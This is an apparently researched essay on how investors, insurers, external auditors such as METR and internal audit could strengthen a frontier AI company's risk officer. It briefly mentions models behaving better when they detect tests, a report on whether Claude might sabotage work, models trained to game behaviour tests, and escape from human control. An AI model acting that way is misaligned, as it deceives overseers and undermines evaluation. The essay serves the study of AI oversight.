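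Anthropic told prospective investors that it might delay, restrict or withhold a model for safety reasons, and that this could weaken its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning is modestly useful to a risk officer because investors who bought shares after reading it would struggle to claim that the company had misled them if it later delayed a release.

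### Would investors with votes help the officer?

Anthropic's biggest outside investors have almost no say in the company. Just before the flotation, Anthropic expected Amazon to own 14.7% of its stock and Google 13.7%, in shares that generally don't vote, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The Next Web reported that Google also has no board seat and no right to send an observer. These limits shield a cautious risk officer from investor pressure like the push for Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023.

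But some investors might take the officer's side. Many pension and index funds own a slice of nearly every listed company, so they have more to lose from a catastrophe that damages the whole economy than from a bad year at one AI developer. Suppose a fund has 1% of its money in Anthropic. A delay that cuts Anthropic's share price by 10% costs the fund 0.1% of its value. A catastrophe that cuts every share price by 10% costs it 10%, a hundred times as much. On these numbers, the fund should expect to gain from the delay if it lowers the chance of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point.

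One percentage point is a lot to expect from a single delay, so a fund wouldn't support every cautious decision. A founder with nearly all their wealth in Anthropic would need far more persuading, at least on financial grounds, because the delay would cost them about as much as the catastrophe would. Anthropic's share structure leaves the general vote with the founders, who have more to lose from a delay than a diversified fund does.

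Amazon and Google would be stranger allies for the risk officer because they also compete with Anthropic. Anthropic sells about 44% of its services by revenue through cloud companies' marketplaces, and it writes in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors." If Google could block the release of a new Claude model, nobody could be sure whether it was worried about biological weapons or about sales of Gemini. Competition authorities might also object. The risk officer therefore loses little when these partners are excluded from voting.

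On balance, non-voting shares help a cautious officer as long as the founders are cautious too. If the founders stop listening, unhappy investors can only sell their shares, sue, or complain in public.

### How an insurer might make a company more careful

Insurance can make a company less careful because the insurer will pay for some of its mistakes, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers guard against it by making the customer pay the first part of any loss, charging riskier customers more, and requiring precautions. They can also exclude a risk from the policy.

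Insurers would help a risk officer most by making a precaution a condition of cover. If a policy covered only models that the officer had approved, the officer could tell the chief executive that a release without approval would be uninsured. A discount for good safety practices would help less. An exclusion for everything related to AI doesn't help the officer, because it removes cover from careful and careless companies alike.

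*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers can act as private regulators. An insurer sees claims from many customers, so it can learn which precautions work. Unlike a government inspector, it pays when a customer has an accident, so it has a reason to insist on those precautions, and competition gives it a reason to do so cheaply.

In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance*, Abraham and Schwarcz (2022) doubt that insurers get customers to work more safely very often. An insurer can profit from dangerous customers if it charges them enough, and raising the price or narrowing the cover is usually easier than changing how a customer works. Research into safer methods is expensive, and competing insurers can copy the results. A customer who dislikes one insurer's conditions can also switch to another when the policy ends.

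Much depends on whether an insurer can check a precaution for less than it would save in claims. For *The Missing Monitor in Corporate Governance* (2007), Baker and Griffith interviewed people in the business of liability insurance for directors and officers. They found that insurers did very little to monitor the companies they covered or to improve how they were run. This is discouraging because these insurers pay when investors sue a company's leaders, so they might be expected to ask whether the board listens to its risk officer.

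### Boilers and cyberattacks

The most favourable precedent is the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which a group of engineers and businessmen founded in Connecticut in 1866, when steam boilers often exploded. It sold inspection and insurance together. Its inspectors visited factories, looked for corrosion and faulty safety valves, and recommended repairs. An owner who ignored their advice could lose the insurance. Boiler insurers have often spent more on inspections than on claims, which is a good sign that they thought preventing accidents was cheaper.

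Insurers' inspections alone didn't stop the explosions. American factories kept installing boilers, and by about 1910, more than forty years after the company was founded, North America was still having over 1,000 explosions a year. In 1905 an explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state then made rules for boilers, and engineers published a national code a few years later with the insurers' help. Many states later made the code law and let insurers' inspectors carry out the required inspections, so owners could no longer avoid inspection by going without insurance. The laws, the insurers' expertise, and better steel and design all helped make explosions much rarer.

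Cyber insurance is a weaker precedent. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, estimates that this market took about twenty years to mature and says it never developed good ways to verify customers' security. Insurers mostly sent out questionnaires. CSIS also credits those questionnaires with shaping companies' security practices when legislation was slow, which is possible because a questionnaire can influence a company even if nobody checks the answers.

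An insurer that relies on a company's answers may learn that they are wrong only after an attack. International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, told the insurer Travelers that it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). After a ransomware attack in May 2022, Travelers found that the company had used it only for its firewall, and sued to cancel the policy. The two sides soon agreed to treat the policy as void.

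Insurers became stricter after losing money. They raised prices, narrowed cover and used more data, as Semafor describes, and many began to require multi-factor authentication. This precedent is discouraging for a risk officer at an AI company, because the insurers learned from a long series of moderate losses and may not get that chance with engineered pandemics.

| | Boilers | Cyberattacks | An AI catastrophe |
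|---|---|---|---|
| Can an inspector see the danger? | Usually | Partly, and it changes often | Only with deep access to the model and the company |
| Do insurers have past losses to learn from? | Yes | Yes, after some years | No |
| Could one fault hit many customers at once? | Rarely | Sometimes | Yes |
| Does the policy cover most of the damage? | Usually | Partly | No |

### What insurers offer AI companies now

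Since late 2025, insurers have mostly been moving away from covering AI risks. AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude them from business policies, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. Berkley's proposed exclusion covered any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so the insurer could refuse payment even if a claimant only alleged that AI was involved.

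In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the insurance industry, introduced a generative AI exclusion that insurers can add to general liability policies. The law firm Jones Day (2026) expects many insurers to adopt it. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI, according to a report in The Information that CSIS cites. Insurers may still choose not to use the exclusion, and AIG has said it has no current plans to.

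The insurers have understandable reasons. The Geneva Association, an insurance research body, tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for insurability, and it clearly failed three. Insurers don't know how large a single loss could be or what a typical loss costs, and they can't see how their customers use AI. CSIS lists AI-related losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, for wrong advice from an Air Canada chatbot, to Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement. It would be difficult to set a sensible price from examples like these.

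Most of the exclusions affect businesses that use AI, not the companies that develop it, but they could still influence developers indirectly. A hospital that can't insure itself against a model's errors might ask the developer to pay for them. Standard contracts usually cap developers' liability at about a year's fees, though most of the large developers promise to cover customers' copyright claims. Anthropic has given some indemnities (promises to pay another party's losses) with no upper limit, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). An unlimited, uninsured promise gives a company good reason to be careful, but so far these promises mostly concern ordinary legal disputes.

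A small but growing market covers AI risks instead of excluding them. The insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its products in June 2026, and underwriters at Beazley ask about a customer's AI governance before offering cover. Armilla, a start-up, sells AI cover with Lloyd's, according to National Law Review's *The Continued Proliferation of AI Exclusions*. CSIS puts the limit of such products at $25 million to $50 million per customer.

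The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, or AIUC, comes closest to the boiler model. It has written a standard called AIUC-1 for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. An outside auditor tests an agent against the standard, and a company that passes can buy insurance against some harms the agent might cause. The standard covers areas including security, reliability and accountability. Under it, companies state which changes to a system need approval and who is responsible for approving them. This resembles the approval clause a risk officer would want, but the company chooses the person and can replace them. AIUC-1 is also designed mainly for products that businesses use, not for deciding whether a developer should train or release its most capable model.

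Trout, who works for AIUC, argues that insurers could correct AI companies' weak incentives to take care. AIUC gains if people believe this, but the argument doesn't depend on who makes it. However, the leading developers can buy very little insurance, which limits insurers' ability to change those incentives.

OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks in 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Insurance Journal (2025). Another source told the newspaper that the figure was much lower, but its sources all agreed that the cover was far too small for the lawsuits OpenAI faced. Anthropic's limit isn't public, but its insurance did not pay for all of the $1.5 billion settlement, and Sellers reports that cover for its directors has become more expensive.

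At this size, even a generous discount would be trivial. Suppose $300 million of cover costs $15 million a year and the insurer halves the price for any company that obeys its risk officer. The company would save $7.5 million a year, about what Anthropic earned in an hour in the third quarter of 2026.

Both OpenAI and Anthropic have considered setting aside investors' money to pay claims. One way to do this is to create a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures. A captive may be good financial planning, but it would be useless to a risk officer, because the chief executive would in effect control both the insurer and the company it insures.

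### When the loss is bigger than the company

A liability insurer pays only up to the policy's limit, and the company pays only until it runs out of money. The worst outcomes therefore affect both of them less than they affect everyone else.

Suppose a company has $300 million of insurance and can pay another $100 billion itself. Its new model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and better safeguards would halve that chance. The table shows how much the safeguards would save each group on average, assuming courts hold the company responsible for all the damage.

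| Size of the disaster | Insurer saves | Company saves | Victims save |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0.5 million | $0 | $0 |
| $10 billion | $1.5 million | $48.5 million | $0 |
| $5 trillion | $1.5 million | $500 million | $24.5 billion |

Between the second row and the third, the disaster becomes 500 times worse but the insurer's saving stays the same. If the safeguards cost $1 billion, they would be well worth having in the $5 trillion case, but neither the insurer nor the company would pay for them on financial grounds alone. A real insurer would also spend most of its effort on the losses it expects to pay, which come from copyright claims and chatbots that give bad advice, and would give little help to a risk officer worried about biological weapons.

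Selling much higher limits would be risky for an insurer because one fault in a model used by thousands of businesses could produce thousands of claims at once. Insurance works by collecting premiums from many customers who are unlikely to have accidents at the same time. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said the industry doesn't yet have enough capacity to cover the developers of the most advanced models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that after a severe incident the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity or the expertise to cover the harm.

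The United States faced a similar problem with nuclear power. Private insurers were unwilling to cover power stations in full, so in 1957 it passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits operators' liability and helps cover it. Each operator now buys private insurance, and all operators must contribute if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has called for AI companies to be required to buy liability insurance, as nuclear operators are.

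A shared layer of this kind could give risk officers allies at rival labs. If OpenAI and Google had to help pay for a disaster caused by Anthropic, they would have a financial reason to want Anthropic's officer to be hard to overrule. But CSIS points out that the nuclear scheme covers only about a hundred reactors, in known places, all monitored by one agency. That agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, also licenses the reactors and can order them to shut down, so nuclear insurance supplements a regulator rather than replacing one.

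## External auditors and the companies they examine, 2023 to 2026

A nuclear plant has to admit the regulator's inspectors, but an AI company usually decides whether to let outside examiners in. In 2023 the leading companies gave them little access. METR, a nonprofit then known as ARC Evals, tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude that year. It later said it had worked under confidentiality agreements, without the access it needed for a proper evaluation. By autumn 2026, METR had people working in Anthropic's offices and reading the company's private risk report.

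A risk officer has good reason to want external auditors. Without them, an officer who disagrees with the chief executive about a model has to ask the board to trust one employee's judgment over another's.

### Four jobs that people call auditing

Suppose a company's new model has filters that block questions about biological weapons. A model tester tries to get past the filters. A reviewer of the company's risk report looks for weak evidence anywhere in its argument that the model is safe enough. A compliance auditor checks whether the company followed its own procedures, such as getting the risk officer's approval. An internal auditor works for the company but reports to the board, and can examine any of these.

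A good result on one job is weak evidence about the others. The filters might work well even if the risk officer never saw the test results, and a company can follow every procedure and still release a dangerous model.

| Job | Who selects the auditor | Who pays | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The company | Often the company, but METR takes no fee | The model, and sometimes internal test results | Whatever the agreement with the company allows |
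| Reviewing a risk report (Anthropic's rules) | The company, with the trust's approval | Not specified | A nearly complete private report | Anything that isn't confidential |
| Checking compliance (Anthropic's rules) | The company | Presumably the company, which commissions the review | Not specified | No duty to publish |
| Internal audit | Normally the board | The company | Potentially everything | Normally nothing, because the report goes to the board |

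METR does the first two jobs. It says it is funded by donations, refuses money from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But those companies do supply it with large numbers of free tokens, the units in which they sell access to their models.

### Anthropic's rules for reviewers

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy has unusually detailed rules for reviewing a risk report. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, for example because a model behaves better when it detects a test. They also need a reason to be candid, so Anthropic rules out teams whose success depends entirely on continued work with Anthropic and similar companies.

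The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their bosses may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The reviewers and their bosses also can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at the company. Anthropic has to consult its board about the choice of reviewer and get the trust's approval.

The reviewers see nearly everything in the risk report. Anthropic can remove a passage from their copy only to obey the law or protect its legal rights, not merely because it is sensitive. Reviewers assess the report's evidence and reasoning, as well as the redactions in the public version. They can't publish trade secrets or details such as a model's size, but they can criticise the report and Anthropic's conduct during the review.

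The weakness of the outside review is that Anthropic doesn't have to wait for it. If Anthropic sent a risk report to the board and the trust on 1 March, the reviewer might receive it on 8 March and publish comments on 7 April. By then, Anthropic could have been acting on the report for five weeks. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review completed before the board and the trust do theirs, but the chief executive and the officer would still have decided first.

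Under a separate rule, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. The reviewer could find that Anthropic released a model without the officer's approval, but doesn't assess whether the officer was right to approve a release. The trust's power to approve reviewers doesn't clearly cover this one, so management could choose the firm that checks its compliance.

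### What an adverse opinion does for a risk officer

In May 2026, after reviewing what Anthropic's February risk report said about automated AI research, METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). This was similar to an adverse opinion, in which accountants tell readers not to rely on a company's accounts.

Part of Anthropic's evidence was a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk because of its sample size, wording and coarse questions. METR's own research had also found that people answer such questions inaccurately. METR added that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

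If the risk officer had made the same criticisms in February, the chief executive could have called them too cautious. By May an outside expert had published them, so the officer could have shown them to the directors, the trustees and the staff. Moving the officer to another job would then have looked much worse than in February.

The Responsible Scaling Officer and the chief executive had both approved the February report, so METR was also criticising the officer. An adverse opinion helps an officer most when they have already objected or want a reason to demand better evidence next time. A favourable opinion can hurt an officer who objects. HBOS, for example, could answer Paul Moore's allegations by pointing out that KPMG had investigated and not upheld them.

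METR's opinion did not stop Anthropic from developing models, including Claude Opus 5.5, which METR tested before its release in September, according to METR's list of its work. Anthropic's policy doesn't require it to delay a model, redo its analysis or even reply when a reviewer disagrees. Continuing development wasn't necessarily reckless, since a badly supported conclusion can still be correct.

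An accountant's adverse opinion is powerful because others have agreed in advance to act on it. The Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's accounts with an adverse opinion attached, and many loan contracts let the lender demand early repayment if the company receives one.

An AI company could adopt a similar rule:

> If an external reviewer concludes that a risk report does not support its conclusion, the company will not release a more capable model until the reviewer withdraws the objection or the trust approves the release.

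This would let a risk officer delay a release by convincing a reviewer instead of the chief executive. But it would also give the company a strong reason to pick reviewers who rarely object, and reviewers might be more hesitant to object when they know how much a delay costs. Having the trust approve reviewers would help with the first problem. An insurer could make a satisfactory audit a condition of cover, but AI companies can buy only small policies, so the insurer wouldn't have much influence.

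### What happens when the company pays

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many polluting plants there had to get an outside audit every year, but each plant chose its own auditor and paid the bill. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system. Their trial covered 473 plants over two years, and they picked about half of them at random for these changes:

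- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, which was higher than the usual price.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their measurements were accurate.

The other plants kept hiring their own auditors, who reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust). The researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met a pollution limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference was not simply due to the new system attracting more honest people.

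Plants under the new system also cut their pollution by a modest average of 0.21 standard deviations, and most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

This is strong evidence that auditors become more honest when the company they examine doesn't choose and pay them. But the researchers introduced most of the changes together, so they couldn't separate the effect of the payment from that of the repeat measurements. The auditors also sent their reports to a regulator that could close a plant or have its electricity cut off. The regulator tended to reserve these penalties for the worst offenders, which probably explains why the dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. If no one had been able to act on the honest reports, the plants might have cut pollution much less.

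*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) isolates the effect of payment better. Rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its bonds. In 1970, Moody's began charging the companies that issue the bonds, but Standard and Poor's continued to charge investors until 1974. The paper compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after Standard and Poor's switched.

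Before the switch, Moody's gave higher ratings on average. Afterwards the gap disappeared because Standard and Poor's ratings rose. They rose only where the conflict of interest was greater, on bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or were lower quality. If Standard and Poor's had simply decided that its ratings were too strict, it would have had little reason to raise them mainly for its most valuable customers.

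The study doesn't establish which ratings were more accurate. The agencies also had many customers, so losing one issuer cost them little. An auditor of advanced AI has perhaps five potential customers and could lose a fifth of its market by offending one.

METR avoids the payment problem by taking no fees. It raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it could probably afford to buy some of the computing it gets for free. But only a company can grant access to its own internal data, which gives it leverage even over an auditor it doesn't pay. METR has acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

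Gujarat's system would be hard to copy in full because there are too few qualified auditors to assign at random. Its repeat measurements would be easier to adopt. A second team could read the same private evidence as the first and publish only whether it agreed.

### METR inside Anthropic

METR's access has improved a lot in three years. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025), METR saw both the redacted and unredacted drafts of the report, which covers whether Claude might sabotage people's work. METR warned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

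Some later work had weaker terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have blocked the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. But a company with that power might not need to use it, because reviewers know about it while they are writing.

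On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it was giving a six-person METR team access like an employee's. The team has company hardware and desks, and can use internal tools to almost the same extent as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto publication of the team's risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. But it can require the team to redact certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes reported in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

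Anthropic named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It had recently signed a White House accord in which AI developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic wants evaluators to own no equity in the company they examine and not to depend on it for money or operations. Accenture is a borderline case because it earns money by helping clients use Claude, although this is a small part of its very large consulting business.

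METR's most important work at Anthropic so far is its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people spent eleven weeks on it, from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and AI use. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

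The team compared how fast Anthropic's models had improved since October 2025 with how fast they had improved between March 2024 and October 2025. On its main measure, an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast in the later period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

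METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up, and was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the explanation. The benchmarks mostly involve tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower.

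### How the August report looked from inside

METR also reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in July was low, but criticised how the public report described the acceleration. This description mattered because Anthropic's threshold was an acceleration by a factor of 2.

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compared the public wording with what METR had read in the private version:

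| Estimate | How much faster |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Anthropic's private report, August | Just under 2, and plausibly more |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |
| METR's benchmark estimate, November | 1.9 |
| METR's overall judgment, November | About 2 |

These figures don't all measure exactly the same thing, but they are close. Anthropic thought its private estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, so its public statement wasn't false. But it was misleading, because a reader would not have guessed how close the company was to its threshold. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

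An ordinary reader could not have found this problem without the full report. Two hundred or more employees received that report and could have found it, but disclosing it would have meant publicly accusing their own company. METR could also compare the two versions, and its staff did not risk their salaries by reporting what they found.

Five days after METR published its work, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. It is hard to tell how much METR contributed. Anthropic had begun changing its warning to investors three days before METR published, but it had probably seen METR's draft by then, because it had the right to redact the draft. Other people had reached the same conclusion. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that the threshold seemed to have "already been crossed" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

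At most, METR helped an officer who wanted to report that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, but it could not make Anthropic act on that report.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose this and to list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss, which included important intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

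Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. This is a fair concern for safety as well as commercial reasons, because a detailed account of how Anthropic speeds up its research might help its rivals do the same. But an outside researcher would need the evidence on bottlenecks to judge whether the acceleration will continue. Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, and endorses a suggestion that Congress subpoena the company for the rest.

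Midway through the work, Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable, before METR had reached any conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny. That check would have been useful to a risk officer, since Jan Leike complained that the safety team at OpenAI couldn't get enough computing power. An auditor who works by invitation can report that a company refused access but can't compel the company to grant it.

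METR also disclosed that one member of its team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict of interest checked that person's work. Anthropic's rules for reviewers forbid conflicts of interest in general but don't mention job offers, which are a serious temptation in a field where the companies pay far more than nonprofits do.

METR also found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and OpenAI then widened that monitoring.

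### The researchers OpenAI dismissed

Auditors depend on employees who will speak to them frankly. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information.

All three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI had communicated about the dismissals was discouraging open disagreement over safety. OpenAI told the Associated Press that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

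The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. OpenAI could have objected to particular information that the researchers passed on, while the researchers thought an outside evaluator needed it. If so, the two sides disagree about how much an employee may tell an auditor without asking first. Outsiders can't settle this because OpenAI hasn't published the messages or its investigation.

The dismissals could make auditing harder whoever is right. An employee who isn't sure what the rules allow will probably say less, and an auditor won't know what the employee left out. California's whistleblower rules wouldn't necessarily help, because they cover reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or suitable people inside the company, but not to METR.

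A better agreement between a company and its auditor would state in writing which employees may speak to the auditor, what they may share, and that the company won't discipline them for answering the auditor's questions. It could also have the auditor tell the board, not just management, when employees seem afraid to talk. A risk officer should want the same protection, because the officer has the most to tell the auditor.

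### Are there standards to audit against?

Accountants judge a company's books against detailed rules that its managers didn't write, but AI auditors mostly have to use the company's own policy or their own judgment. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Miles Brundage founded after leading policy research at OpenAI, wants to change this by developing standards. It doesn't plan to carry out audits itself.

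In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, auditors examine a company for a limited time with limited access to private information. At the highest, they check it continuously, using methods that should work even if the company tries to deceive them. The paper recommends the lowest level as a starting point for advanced AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers.

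The levels would help a board compare one audit with another. METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic were more thorough than a few days of testing through a public interface, but a company could call both "independent evaluation" in a press release. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine how companies use models internally and make safety decisions, as well as the products they release. That would include whether management listens to its risk officer.

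Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. A company that reports good scores on a test of its model's behavior may have trained the model, perhaps by accident, to do well on that test. Cotra, who was expressing a personal view and not METR's, thinks researchers need to see the evidence itself before they can develop good standards.

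Cotra's objection is strongest on the question the public cares about most, whether a model is safe. METR's own estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so two honest auditors could easily disagree about whether the company had reached a threshold of 2. The objection matters less for procedure, because an auditor doesn't need a mature science of AI risk to find out whether the officer saw the test results, what the officer recommended and who overruled it. California will also need a way to judge auditors' competence before its register of AI auditors opens in 2029.

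### Auditors who report to the board

A bank's internal auditors routinely handle those procedural questions. Schuett argued that AI companies should have internal auditors too in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Gomez, Buick and colleagues worked out how companies might do this in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025).

Auditors can examine the model, the systems around it (such as access controls and monitoring), or the company's governance, including who can stop a release and who can override that person. Governance matters most to a risk officer. Examining models is expensive, and the results go out of date quickly as people discover new jailbreaks. Governance changes more slowly and is cheaper to check because auditors can use well-established methods.

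An auditor could pick five recent releases and ask for the dated test results, the officer's written advice and the final decision for each. If the officer advised against two releases and the chief executive approved both, the board would see a pattern it might miss when reviewing each release separately. If the officer had never objected to anything, the auditor would also have reason to ask why.

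Timing would still be a problem. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that developers release major models about every 110 days, so a developer audited once a year would release roughly three between audits. Quarterly or continuous checks would help, but they would interrupt safety staff more often, and those staff are usually short of time.

Companies may find it easier to open their files to an internal auditor than to an outsider. Outside auditors are an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, though it believes no one accessed sensitive information in either. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in having a senior employee run the audits and bring in outside specialists, who get only the access each job requires. The specialists might read the most sensitive documents in a secure room, but not copy them.

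An internal auditor, like a risk officer, is an employee and will also be afraid to object unless the board controls the auditor's appointment, removal and budget.

Gomez and colleagues found little evidence in December 2025 that any leading AI developer had audits of this kind covering its governance or safety framework. The European code of practice asks companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking how they manage severe risks and to have the results reported to the board, but it lets them decide who does the checking.

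The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal auditors, but Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, does not. Most large listed companies have them anyway, mainly to check financial controls. Anthropic's board could ask internal auditors to examine how the company handles its Responsible Scaling Officer's objections and report to the board's safety and risk committee.
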